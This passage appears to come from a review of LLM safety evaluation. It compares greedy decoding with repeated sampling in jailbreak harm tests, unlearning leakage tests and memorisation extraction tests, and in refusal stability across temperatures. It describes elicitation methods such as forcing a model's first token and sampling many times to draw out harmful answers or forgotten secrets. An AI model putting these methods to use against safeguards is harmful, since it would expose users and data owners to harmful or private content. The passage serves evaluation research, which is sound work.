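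Some of the 100 answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request, and a keyword check can count those as harmful. Nguyen and colleagues warn that selecting among many answers can amplify false positives, and they had no independent labels to show which judge was more accurate. But neither judge found any harmful answers in their baseline run of the same 50 requests, so repeated sampling still made a large difference under the stricter judge, although half as large as under the keyword check.

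### An earlier comparison with 1,024 samples

Scholten and colleagues had already compared greedy and sampled answers on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests. They drew 1,024 answers per request from three older models, Phi-1.5, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. They set top-p to 0.9 and limited each answer to 128 tokens. They then used a classifier from another benchmark, HarmBench, to estimate the probability that each answer was toxic.

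For each model, they plotted the 1,024 scores for a single request and marked the average and the greedy answer's score. The average was higher than the greedy score in all three cases. This compares average harm, which the 10,000-sample counts can't do, and it favours the view that greedy testing understates risk. But one request per model is very little evidence, because greedy decoding can overstate risk as well as understate it.

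For each request in the full benchmark, Scholten and colleagues calculated the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the probability of a toxic answer. They concluded that greedy decoding underestimates toxicity and that none of the three models is robust under sampling.

However, at the 99% confidence level that the paper uses in its other experiments, even 1,024 harmless answers give a bound of 0.45%, and one harmful answer among the 1,024 raises it only to 0.65%. So when the greedy answer is harmless, the bound has to be well above 0.45% to be evidence that greedy testing missed a risk.

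### Eight samples on a mixture of prompts

Joshi and colleagues compare greedy answers with much smaller sets of sampled answers. Their prompts include direct requests from collections such as JailbreakBench and HarmBench, and versions that wrap the request in a story or role-play. Other versions tell the model either that a safety team will audit its answer or that nobody will see it. They sample at temperature 0.7 or 1 with top-p 0.9, and their main results use eight samples per prompt. The last column gives the illusion index, the share of the eight-sample risk that the greedy test misses.

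| Model | Greedy harm rate | At least one harmful answer in 8 | Difference in points | Illusion index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-2 | 60% | 75% | 15 | 0.20 |
| Vicuna-7B | 52% | 70% | 18 | 0.26 |
| Mistral-7B | 30% | 55% | 25 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19% | 45% | 26 | 0.58 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 13% | 40% | 27 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6% | 32% | 26 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 3% | 28% | 25 | 0.89 |

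These numbers may not be measurements, because the table's caption refers to simulations and Joshi and colleagues don't say how many prompts they used or which judge labelled the answers. They also write that many models reach 10% to 30% at 16 or 32 samples, but in the table every model except one is already above 30% at eight. The table is safer to use as an illustration of their argument than as evidence for it.

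Even at face value, the table only weakly supports the claim that stronger models hide more risk. Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill both show a 25-point difference between the two tests, but the index is 0.45 for one and 0.89 for the other. The risk over eight samples also falls steadily down the table, so a greedy test would have ranked all seven models correctly.

The limits on average q apply here too. For Llama-3.1-8B, a rate of 32% over eight draws implies an average q between 4% and 32%, and the greedy rate of 6% is inside that range. DeepSeek-R1-Distill is the only model whose range begins above its greedy rate, at 3.5% compared with 3%. For the other six models, the greedy test could overstate the harm rate for single answers.

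The figures are also hard to compare with those for plain requests. Llama-3.1-8B has a 32% rate here after eight samples, but it gave a harmful answer to only 11% of StrongREJECT requests after 100 samples. The role-play prompts may account for much of that gap.

### Forcing the first token

Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, looked at the first token for the point where harmful and harmless answers diverge, which sampling whole answers does not directly show. For each JailbreakBench request, they took the 100 most probable first tokens, made the model begin its answer with each one, and sampled 100 continuations from each. This gives 10,000 answers per request, as in the StrongREJECT experiment, but divides them evenly among first tokens that the model would choose with very different probabilities.

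A branch here is a first token together with everything that can follow it. A branch counts as high-risk if at least half of its continuations are harmful. Continuations were sampled at temperature 0.8 and top-p 0.95, with a limit of 384 tokens. The table covers plain requests for which none of the sampled continuations of the most probable first token were harmful.

| Model | Requests with no harm in the top branch | Of these, requests with a high-risk branch elsewhere | Share |
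| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 64 | 34 | 53.1% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 94 | 64 | 68.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 (27B) | 87 | 30 | 34.5% |

A harmless top branch is stronger evidence of safety than a harmless greedy answer, because it consists of 100 answers that share the greedy first token and are sampled from there. If none of the 100 is harmful, the 95% upper bound on the risk within that branch is 2.95%. Even so, for about two thirds of the requests to Gemma 4 with a harmless top branch, a different first token led to harmful answers at least half the time.

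Occasional false alarms matter much less here than in a search for one harmful answer in 10,000, because a branch needs about 50 harmful verdicts to count as high-risk. A consistently lenient or strict judge would still shift the results. The judge, Qwen 3.8, was also one of the three models tested, and it was instructed to count any attempt to comply as harmful, even if the answer was vague, wrong or useless. Zhou and Wang acknowledge that using one judge throughout makes their results comparable with each other but doesn't show that another judge would agree.

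How much a high-risk branch adds to q depends on how often the model enters it. If p(v) is the probability that an answer begins with token v, and h(v) is the probability that an answer with that beginning is harmful, then

q = Σ p(v) × h(v),

where the sum runs over all possible first tokens. A branch that is harmful 90% of the time but has a probability of 1 in 10,000 adds only 0.009 percentage points to q.

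Zhou and Wang report Gemma 4's average harm rate over the 100 plain requests under three weightings of the first token. The rate is 3.51% when every answer starts with the most probable token, 3.54% when first tokens are weighted by their probability at the deployed settings, and 14.24% when all 100 branches are weighted equally. High-risk branches are common among the 100 candidates, but the model hardly ever samples them, so they add little to the rate at the deployed settings.

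Truncation is part of the reason, but not the main one. Top-p at 0.95 removes every alternative when the first choice has a probability of 95% or more. Yet the weighted rate is still only 3.59% when calculated from the first-token probabilities before temperature and truncation.

Most of the 3.5% comes from a few requests. The top branch showed no harm for 94 of the 100 requests, so the other six must average about 58% to give the overall 3.51%. A greedy test could detect most of that risk, because Gemma 4 often answers those requests harmfully after its most probable first token. However, the experiment doesn't include fully greedy answers, so it doesn't show how much harm greedy choices later in the answer would hide or exaggerate.

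These results are consistent with the large counts from 10,000 samples. If the rate for the six risky requests is the same with and without weighting, the increase from 3.51% to 3.54% comes entirely from the other 94, whose average q is about 0.03%. A request with that q would have a 95% chance of producing at least one harmful answer in 10,000 draws, although a single user would almost never see one.

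Unlikely branches also matter more when the settings change. A first token that is 10,000 times less probable than the leading one at temperature 1 is only 100 times less probable at temperature 2. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can also force the first token, as the experiment did, so its low original probability no longer offers protection.

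## Tests of information a model should have forgotten or should not repeat

The results of the harmfulness experiments depended heavily on the judge, because people and models disagree about which answers are harmful. Tests for leaked information depend less on the judge, because the tester knows the forbidden answer in advance, such as a name, a price or a page of a novel, and can check every output against it.

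Some of these tests concern machine unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it loses specified information, such as someone's private data, but keeps its other abilities. Others check whether a model has memorised a passage, meaning that training has made it unusually likely to reproduce that passage. Testers give the model the start of the passage and check how it continues. In both cases, the query risk q is the probability that one sampled answer contains the forbidden information.

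### A model trained to forget Harry Potter

Scholten and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They asked it questions about the books and counted any answer containing the right keyword as a leak. Under greedy decoding, the model seemed to have forgotten the material, but random sampling still produced correct answers. For 38% of the questions, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on q was above 10%.

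In conference slides, Scholten and colleagues illustrate the problem with the question of who Harry Potter's best friends are. The greedy answer is "Frank and Sarah", which leaks nothing, but one of the sampled answers is "Ron and Hermione".

The 38% is an upper bound, which can easily be mistaken for an estimate. Even 43 answers with no leaks give an upper bound just above 10% at the 99% confidence level that Scholten and colleagues use.

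The default, however, was 1,024 answers per question. With that many, the bound exceeds 10% only if about 80 answers (8%) leak. If the Harry Potter test used the default, the model did often give the right keyword for those questions, and the bound is only slightly higher than the estimate.

### Equal greedy scores with different distributions

Harry Potter is so widely discussed that it is hard to know how a model would answer if it had not been trained on the books. The benchmark TOFU avoids this problem by asking 20 questions about each of 200 fictitious authors. Researchers train a model on all 200 authors, then try to make it forget some.

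Scholten and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers to one TOFU question from models that had undergone different kinds of unlearning. They scored each answer with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of its wording matches the reference answer in the same order. Some pairs of models had identical greedy scores but clearly different distributions of sampled scores.

Across the benchmark, greedy decoding did not always understate the average score. The greedy score matched the average sampled score for gradient ascent, which trains the model away from the forbidden answers, and for gradient difference, which also trains it to keep its other answers. Scholten and colleagues argue that these models still leak because the scores vary so much from one sampled answer to the next. Their combined score adds twice the standard deviation to the average, so an average of 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives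 0.5.

But ROUGE-L can vary for reasons unrelated to the secret. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an invented author who writes historical fiction. An answer that says she writes fantasy scores 0.8, because nearly all the other words match the reference. A model could therefore produce a wide range of scores just by varying its phrasing.

### The worst of k answers

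Reisizadeh and colleagues measure how much is leaked by the most revealing answer a user would get in several attempts. A tester draws k answers to a question, scores each from 0 for no leak to 1 for a complete leak, and keeps the highest score. Their measure, leak@k, is the expected value of that score. If every score is either 0 or 1, leak@k is the k-draw risk, with leaks counted instead of harmful answers.

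The simplest way to estimate leak@k is to draw k answers and record the highest score. This is right on average but noisy. Reisizadeh and colleagues instead draw a larger number n and average the highest score over every possible choice of k answers from the n. With the scores sorted from lowest, s(1), to highest, s(n), and s(0) set to 0, the average is

Σ (s(j) - s(j-1)) × (1 - C(j-1, k)/C(n, k)),

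where the sum runs over j from 1 to n, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

Suppose four answers score 0, 0, 0.5 and 1, and k is 2. Of the six possible pairs, one has a highest score of 0, two have 0.5 and three have 1, so the average highest score is 4/6, or 0.67. The formula gives the same result: 0.5 × 5/6 + 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.67. The estimate is unbiased, so over many repetitions of the whole procedure it would average the true leak@k.

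The leak@k estimate for a single question can still be far off. Reisizadeh and colleagues drew 200 answers per question and calculated leak@k for k up to 128. If one of the 200 answers leaks, the estimate at k = 128 is 64%, and if none does, it is zero. Averaging over hundreds of questions removes most of this noise. When they repeated the test 25 times with different seeds, the standard deviation of the benchmark score was at most 0.7 percentage points.

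### Results on invented authors

In the main TOFU experiment, Reisizadeh and colleagues tried to make Llama-3.2-1B forget 20 of the 200 authors, then asked it the 400 questions about those 20, sampling at temperature 1 without truncation. They used another model to check whether each answer implied the reference answer, which avoids the weakness of ROUGE-L.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is an unlearning method that penalises a model for giving the forbidden answers a higher probability than the original model did. BLUR-NPO is a variant. The last row of the table is for a model trained without any information about the 20 authors.

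| Model | Greedy answers that leak | Single sampled answers that leak | Questions with a leak in 128 answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before unlearning | 34.3% | 30.8% | 88.6% |
| Gradient difference | 29.5% | 26.1% | 83.5% |
| NPO with an entropy penalty | 25.2% | 24.6% | 76.4% |
| NPO | 19.0% | 20.5% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 9.5% | 11.1% | 55.2% |
| Never trained on the 20 authors | 8.3% | 16.8% | 62.2% |

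The first two columns compare the greedy rate with the average q, a comparison missing from the 10,000-sample harmfulness experiment. For the unlearned models, the two differ by at most 3.4 percentage points. Greedy decoding slightly overstates leakage for gradient difference and slightly understates it for NPO.

The averages are close partly because errors on individual questions cancel out. Under NPO, the greedy answer was safe for 81% of the questions, but sampled answers to those questions leaked 10.7% of the time. For the other 19%, the greedy answer leaked, but only 62.4% of sampled answers did. Sampled leaks were still about six times as common where the greedy answer had leaked, so the greedy result was informative about individual questions. But it was a poor guide to repeated use, because a question with a 10.7% chance of leaking on each draw will leak at least once in ten draws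 about two times in three.

The methods ranked in mostly the same order under sampling as under greedy decoding, unlike the two models in the harmfulness test, whose order reversed. The first five rows of the table are in the same order in every column. One exception is LoUK, another unlearning method, which leaked less than BLUR-NPO on a single draw (4.9% compared with 10.9% in the same set of results) but more within 128 draws (60.2% compared with 55.2%). A greedy test may therefore work fairly well for a developer who only wants to pick the best of several methods, even though it gives little idea of how much each one leaks over many draws.

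With top-p at 0.2, leakage on TOFU hardly rose with the number of draws, even at temperature 1. This setting leaves only one candidate token whenever the most likely token has a probability of at least 20%, so it is close to greedy decoding.

### Correct guesses

The last row of the table most weakens the claim that unlearned models still hold the information they were meant to forget. A model that had never been trained on the 20 authors gave a "leaking" answer to 62.2% of the questions within 128 draws. These answers must be correct guesses or answers that the scoring model wrongly marked as leaks. For example, some TOFU questions are about an author's genre, which a model could guess because the number of genres is limited.

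NPO's 74.5% is about 12 points above this baseline, while BLUR-NPO leaks less than a model that never had the information. BLUR-NPO may still retain some secrets, because it could leak a few facts that nobody would guess and make fewer correct guesses elsewhere. But most of the rise with k in the table would have happened even if the models had retained none of the information.

Greedy decoding also underestimated leakage in the baseline. The untrained model's greedy answers leaked 8.3% of the time, half as often as its sampled ones. As a result, BLUR-NPO leaked slightly more than the baseline under greedy decoding but less under sampling.

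The results on MUSE-News, a set of questions about BBC news articles, have the same problem. With NPO, the average ROUGE score, which here measures how much of a short reference answer appears in the output, rose from 0.23 for one draw to 0.94 for the best of 128. The answer to one question, about which bus will replace route 666 to Hel in Poland, is 669. A number close to 666 is an obvious guess, and a model trained without the articles produced "669" at least once in 64 samples, although its greedy answer was irrelevant.

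Guessing is easiest on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge with four options per question. Random guessing has a 90% chance of hitting the right option at least once in eight tries, so a multiple-choice score that rises with more tries is weak evidence of leakage. Reisizadeh and colleagues therefore also asked for free-text answers and had a model grade them. After unlearning with RMU, which scrambles the model's internal representations of the forbidden material, leakage still rose with the number of draws at temperature 1 without truncation. After unlearning with NPO, the answers were gibberish and showed no measurable leakage.

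In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues propose judging an unlearned model by how closely its output distribution matches that of a model trained without the forgotten data. The comparison accounts for guessing, since both models can guess. The method is harder to apply to a large commercial model because the developer would have to train a second one for comparison.

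### How one unlikely token releases the rest

Each token's probability depends on the tokens before it, so a model that produces the first token of a secret may be likely to produce the rest. If the first of six tokens has a probability of 2% and the other five have 95% each once it is in place, the whole secret appears about once in 65 answers. If each of the six had a probability of 2% regardless of the others, it would appear about once in 16 billion. Greedy decoding never produces the secret, because the first token is not the most probable one.

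Reisizadeh and colleagues looked for this pattern in an unlearned model's answers to a MUSE question about the price of a driving test in Northern Ireland. The correct answer is £45.50. They drew 500 answers and examined the ones that leaked. After the pound sign, the "4" had an average probability of 0.18. By the end of the price, the probability of the next correct token had risen to 0.86.

These averages appear to come from only two leaking answers, and prices are partly predictable, since any model that has written "£45.5" is likely to add a zero. Comparing the probabilities with those of a model that had never seen the article would show how much of the rise came from knowledge the model had retained.

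Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) give a clearer example in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, using a model with no unlearning. They gave Pythia-12B the first 50 tokens of a passage from its training data. Greedy decoding reproduced the next 36 tokens exactly, then diverged from the original because the model ranked the correct token second. If it had chosen that token, greedy decoding would have reproduced the rest of the passage. With sampling at temperature 1 from the 40 most probable tokens, the model reproduces the whole 50-token continuation 16.2% of the time.

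### Scoring a known text token by token

Most memorisation tests would have recorded that passage as not extracted. They split a training passage into a beginning and an end, prompt the model with the beginning, and check whether the greedy continuation matches the end. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a toolkit for privacy testing, notes that the probability of extraction under greedy decoding can only be 0 or 1.

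Hayes and colleagues calculated the 16.2% without sampling. A tester who already has the text can feed it to the model and read the probability of each correct token given the correct tokens before it. Multiplying these gives the exact probability that the model generates that token sequence at the chosen decoding settings, and takes about as much compute as generating one greedy answer. To check the method, Hayes and colleagues also drew 1,000 continuations for each of 250 passages, and the observed frequencies agreed with the calculated probabilities.

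By the k-draw formula, a user would need 17 draws for a 95% chance of seeing the Pythia passage at least once.

Token-by-token scoring makes memorisation much easier to measure than harmfulness, because the evaluator has one known text to score, while a harmful answer can take many forms.

Hayes and colleagues applied the method to 10,000 passages of company email from the Enron dataset, which was part of the training data. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the passages from Pythia-2.8B. The share that sampling could be expected to extract levelled off at 9.04% with a very large number of draws. For the larger Pythia-12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%.

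The greedy test overstates what users are likely to see in only a few draws. Its extraction rate for Pythia-2.8B is 1.3%. If extraction means at least a 50% chance of seeing the exact passage, sampling matches that rate only after more than 17 draws. If it means a 99.9% chance, sampling takes more than 169 draws. Both figures imply that about 1.3% of the passages have more than a 4% chance of appearing in a single draw, so a user would see each of them at least once in 25 draws on average.

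### Near misses and chance matches

Requiring an exact match misses copies with small changes, such as a moved comma. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, allowed up to five tokens to be changed, added or removed in a 50-token continuation. They tested OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data. For sampling, they counted a passage as extractable if the model had at least a 0.1% chance per draw of producing it or a near match.

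| Test | Exact matches only | Up to five token edits allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy continuation | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Sampling probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The usual test, which uses greedy decoding and exact matching, finds fewer than a quarter of the passages that the broadest test finds. About half of the difference disappears if the tester keeps greedy decoding but allows small edits, so exact matching is responsible for part of the shortfall.

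Llama 1 13B's greedy continuation of a passage from *The Great Gatsby* differs slightly from the book and has a probability of 14.8%, while the exact text has a probability of 14.3%. Together with other close variants, they have a probability of at least 71.6%. A test that checks whether the greedy output matches the book exactly would score this passage 0, although most sampled continuations reproduce it almost word for word.

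The probabilities of near matches are harder to add up, because a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants with two tokens replaced. Cooper and colleagues estimate that random sampling would need about 100,000 draws per passage to measure a probability of 0.1% reliably. They instead used a form of beam search, which extends the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step and drops the others. This takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples. Adding the probabilities of the near matches it finds gives a lower bound on the total, so the sampling figures in the table are minimums.

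A match can also arise by chance. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) describes a successful greedy extraction of known training data as widely accepted evidence of memorisation. That is reasonable for long passages but less so for short ones. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues gave OLMo 2 32B the openings of Wikipedia passages from its training data and of similar passages written after its training ended. Greedy decoding reproduced the next ten tokens of 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the newer ones, which the model could not have memorised. For the next 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

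The same comparison can detect memorisation that no user would notice. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B to calculate token probabilities for *The Da Vinci Code* and for a book that the same author published after the model's training. Passages covering 68.5% of the older book had higher probabilities than anything comparable in the newer one, which is good evidence that the model had memorised them. But the threshold probability was only 10^-21, and a user would need about 3 × 10^21 draws to expect to see a passage at that threshold. Only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 draws.

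At a positive temperature without truncation, every text has a probability above zero, so a nonzero probability for the forbidden text isn't enough for a privacy or copyright test. The tester has to compare that probability with the probability of similar text the model never saw, and judge whether the forbidden text is likely to appear in the number of draws that users or attackers could realistically make.

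### Attempts to stop the leaks

Scholten and colleagues try to prevent leaks by making the model's answers to forbidden questions less varied. They extend an existing unlearning method with a penalty on entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A smaller term with the opposite sign keeps answers to other questions varied. They also switch to temperature zero when the top token's average probability is above 0.9. In their TOFU experiments, a stronger penalty brought the variation in answers to forbidden questions close to zero and had little effect on the model's general usefulness.

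If this method reduces variation in the model's answers, a greedy test becomes much more informative for those questions, because nearly every user gets the same answer. But if the most probable answer contains the secret, the model will now reveal the secret almost every time, so the method relies on the accompanying unlearning step to make that answer safe.

Reisizadeh and colleagues found that NPO leaked slightly more with an entropy penalty (76.4% over 128 draws) than without one (74.5%). However, they did not fully test the method. Their learning rate was one tenth of the one Scholten and colleagues used, and their description does not mention the switch to temperature zero.

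Their own method, RULE, searches for leaks during training. It draws several answers to each forbidden question, adds those that reveal the secret to the examples the model must unlearn, trains the model further, and repeats the process. On TOFU, this reduced the share of questions with a leak in 128 answers to 4.1%. The score on questions about the remaining authors was 0.397, slightly better than the 0.369 before unlearning. Another method, partial model collapse, which trains a model on its own preferred safe answers, reached 14.9% but lowered that score to 0.235.

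The 4.1% is about one fifteenth of the rate for the model that was never trained on the authors. RULE has therefore suppressed even the correct guesses that such a model would make. This is useful for keeping a particular fact out of the output, but it does not make the model behave as if it had never been trained on the data. Someone who noticed that the model was wrong more often than chance would predict might even work out which authors the developer had tried to remove.

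RULE also needs a list of the secrets and a reliable way to recognise them. On TOFU, it trains on the same questions used in the test, so the low rate may not hold for other wordings. The evaluation method in *A Fully Probabilistic Perspective on Large Language Model Unlearning* (Cheng, Huang and Wang, 2025) addresses this by varying the question and drawing several answers to each version. On MUSE-News, where RULE had to generate its training questions from the articles, the improvement was much smaller. The average score for the best of 128 answers was 0.68, compared with 0.79 for BLUR-NPO, and the score on information the model was supposed to keep fell from 0.32 before unlearning to 0.20.

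*Distinguishable Deletion* takes the opposite approach to the entropy penalty. It argues that when a model writes about forgotten material, its next-token distribution should become nearly uniform, as if it were choosing tokens at random. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a uniform distribution would produce a given six-token secret about once in 10^27 attempts. However, a user who asks about the topic would get nonsense unless the software detects the near-uniform distribution and returns a refusal.

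## Experiments that vary temperature and random seed

A harm rate or leak rate measured at temperature 1 may not hold for a product that runs at 0.6. In a study revised in October 2026, Larsen tested how much refusals depend on temperature and random seed. The study used 876 plain harmful requests from the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench, and four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request with five seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1), without truncation, for a total of 70,080 answers. For the comparison between models, Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

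### Stability and flips

Larsen's Safety Stability Index is the share of a request's answers that have its most common label:

stability = (answers with the most common label) / (all answers).

If all 20 answers are refusals, the index is 1. For the request that got three refusals, nine partial answers and eight full ones, the index is 9/20, or 0.45. The flip rate is the share of requests whose answers do not all have the same label. The last two columns of the table cover all 20 answers per request.

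| Model | Flip rate at temperature 0 | Flip rate at 0.7 | Flip rate at 1 | Average stability | Refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 0.965 | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 0.944 | 79.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 0.938 | 81.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 0.938 | 92.5% |

The flips at temperature zero come from hardware effects and from the judge, which sometimes gave different labels to identical answers.

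Over all 20 answers, an average of 24.9% of requests flipped. The rate fell to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial help as refusal, so more than half of the requests that flipped did so only between refusal and partial help. Flips were concentrated in certain subjects. The index was below 0.8 for 89.3% of the requests for copyrighted text, but for none of the requests about self-harm. A benchmark's flip rate therefore depends heavily on how many borderline requests it contains.

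### What the 98.7% agreement measures

For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen reports that one greedy answer has the same label as the "ground truth" 98.7% of the time, compared with 90.3% for one answer at temperature 1. The ground truth at each temperature is the most common label among the five answers at that temperature, so the 98.7% measures how consistently greedy answers agree with each other, not how accurate greedy testing is. In the example with 20 decisions, greedy agreement would be 100% even though 64% of sampled answers are harmful.

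The agreement figures measure the same quantity as the stability index. If a tester picks one of five answers at random, the probability that it has the most common label is the number of answers with that label divided by five. The average of this probability over requests is the average stability at that temperature. Larsen used a different judge, Llama 3.1 70B, for the agreement figures. With Claude as the judge, the average stability was 0.985 at temperature zero and 0.926 at temperature 1.

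Larsen also reports 92.5% agreement between a single answer's label and the most common label among all 20 answers. Those 20 answers span four temperatures, so their most common label doesn't describe any one deployed system. To find out whether greedy answers represent sampled behaviour, a tester would have to compare the greedy label with the labels of answers sampled at the deployed temperature.

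Even then, the most common label would be a poor measure for a safety test. If a model answers a prompt harmfully 10% of the time, the majority of five answers will be harmless in 99% of tests, and a tester who recorded only the majority would miss the risk. Larsen recommends at least three samples per prompt, which is better than one, but the tester should count the harmful answers instead of recording the majority label.

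### Stability and average harm

A request that always gets a harmful answer is perfectly stable. If there are only two labels, the probability that n independent answers include both is

1 - q^n - (1 - q)^n,

which is the same for a q of 3% as for a q of 97%.

Suppose one model always answers the same six of 100 requests harmfully and always refuses the other 94. Its harm rate is 6% and its flip rate is zero. A second model has a 3% chance of answering each request harmfully, so its harm rate is 3%, but 14% of its requests flip within five answers and 46% within 20. The second model is half as harmful on average but much less stable. Its flip rate depends on how many seeds the tester tries, so flip rates from studies with different numbers of seeds are not comparable.

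In Larsen's results, Gemma 3 12B was the most stable of the four models and refused the fewest requests, while Qwen 3 8B refused the most and had one of the two lowest stability scores. Within each model, requests with more full compliance were less stable, partly because of how the two measures are calculated. When a model refuses most requests every time, a single compliant answer to one of them raises that request's compliance rate and lowers its stability.

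Howard and colleagues separate the two quantities more clearly. Depending on the model, 3.2% to 17.2% of the prompts refused under greedy decoding got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples at temperature 1, compared with 14.5% to 38.2% at temperature 2. The average refusal rate changed much less. On the 1,300 prompts that a model was supposed to refuse, Gemma 4 12B refused 79.2% under greedy decoding and 78.3% at temperature 2. Sampling replaced some greedy refusals with non-refusals, but it also produced refusals where the greedy answer had complied. Qwen 3.8 27B's refusal rate fell the most, from 88.6% to 80.0%, partly because the researchers counted nonsense as a failure to refuse.

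Larsen advises using low temperatures where safety is critical. Lowering the temperature makes the outcome more predictable, but if the greedy answer to a request is harmful, more users will receive it.

Low stability helps a user who keeps asking. Larsen estimates that the median number of attempts needed to get full compliance is only two, but this covers only the 454 of 3,504 combinations of model and request in which at least one of the 20 answers complied. A request with a 1% chance of compliance per answer would get into that group only 18% of the time, and its measured rate would then be at least 5%. The estimate therefore applies to requests that are easy to exploit and is little help in judging tail risk.

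### The low compliance rate at temperature 1

Full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%. That is about half the average across all four temperatures, which is about 6% based on Larsen's label counts. Larsen suggests that answers at high temperature may be less coherent and fail to engage with the request, in which case the lower rate would not mean the model had become safer.

The mechanism is possible in principle. Suppose, for simplicity, that each of a model's answers is a single token. Suppose also that at temperature 1 the model refuses with probability 50%, gives one particular harmful answer with probability 30%, and otherwise gives one of 1,000 equally likely nonsensical answers.

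| Temperature | Refusal | Harmful answer | Nonsense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 73.5% | 26.5% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 3.6% | 91.8% |

As temperature rises, probability shifts first from the refusal to the harmful answer, and then from the harmful answer to nonsense. Whether this happened in Larsen's experiment depends on whether temperature 1 is high enough for these models to produce nonsense.

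For three of Larsen's four models, it probably isn't. In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, La Rosa (2026) tested 13 open models, including those four, on school mathematics and on multiple-choice questions that require reasoning. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, Llama 3.1 8B lost 38 percentage points on the multiple-choice questions, though it had lost only about 8 by temperature 1. Gemma 3 12B and the two Qwen models lost at most 10 over the full range. Most of Llama's loss came from text that ran on to the length limit or never reached an answer.

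Howard and colleagues found even less nonsense when they tested Qwen 2.5 7B on harmful requests that it had refused under greedy decoding. Only 0.1% of its answers at temperature 1 were incoherent or impossible to label, although the test used truncation and shorter answers than Larsen's. Incoherence could therefore explain some of the drop for Llama, but it seems unlikely to have halved compliance across all four models. Some full answers may instead have become partial ones, which would lower the compliance rate while still giving users some of the harmful content. Counts of partial and incoherent answers at each temperature would show how much of the drop each explains.

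### Average harm at different temperatures

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) compared average harm at temperatures 0 and 0.7 in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They gave the 440 unsafe requests in the benchmark SORRY-Bench to Llama-3.2-1B, Mistral-7B and versions of both fine-tuned on ordinary instructions. Average harm was always higher at 0.7 for the Llama-based models, but temperature made no discernible difference for the Mistral-based ones.

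The researchers repeated each training run with five seeds, which here controlled the randomness of the training, not of the answers. The resulting models differed so much that the ranges for the two temperatures overlapped considerably. The widest range was at temperature 0.7, where models fulfilled between 73% and 82% of requests, depending on the training seed. A researcher who had trained only one Llama model might have concluded that a higher temperature made it safer.

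*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, February 2026) borrowed a method from engineers who stress electronic parts to make them fail sooner. The main test used 90 prompts in 18 risk categories from the benchmark AIR-BENCH 2024. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B) answered each prompt 100 times at temperature zero, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, counted an answer as a failure if it was harmful, was gibberish or did not explicitly refuse a harmful request.

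The failure rate was roughly the same at all three temperatures for every model except GPT-OSS-20B, whose rate fell from about 8% at temperature zero to about 3% at 0.8. Gibberish accounted for 6.1 percentage points of the rate at temperature zero, so the drop may mostly reflect more coherent output. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, are prone to incoherence at low temperatures. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) notes that they can get caught in loops of near-identical reasoning. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) found such loops in 28.8% of answers from a heavily compressed version of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero and in 18.0% at 0.6.

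In a preliminary test with other prompts, Gemma's failure rate rose from 5.5% at temperature zero to 7.6% at temperature 1. On the 90 main prompts, its rate at temperature zero was 19.5%, so the choice of prompts affected the failure rate far more than the temperature did.

### Similar scores and different failure rates

Broadwater's main claim is that repeated sampling separates models that look alike on an ordinary benchmark. With three answers per prompt, Gemma scored 0.978 and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989. With 100 answers per prompt, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS-20B failed 7.8% of the time.

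Both results come from runs at temperature zero, so they aren't a comparison of greedy decoding with sampling. They also use different scoring: the benchmark score gives half a point to an answer that neither refuses nor does direct harm, while the failure rate counts it as a full failure. Such answers made up 14.1% of Gemma's answers and 0.5% of GPT-OSS-20B's. If only harmful answers count as failures, the failure rate is 5.4% for Gemma and 1.3% for GPT-OSS-20B.

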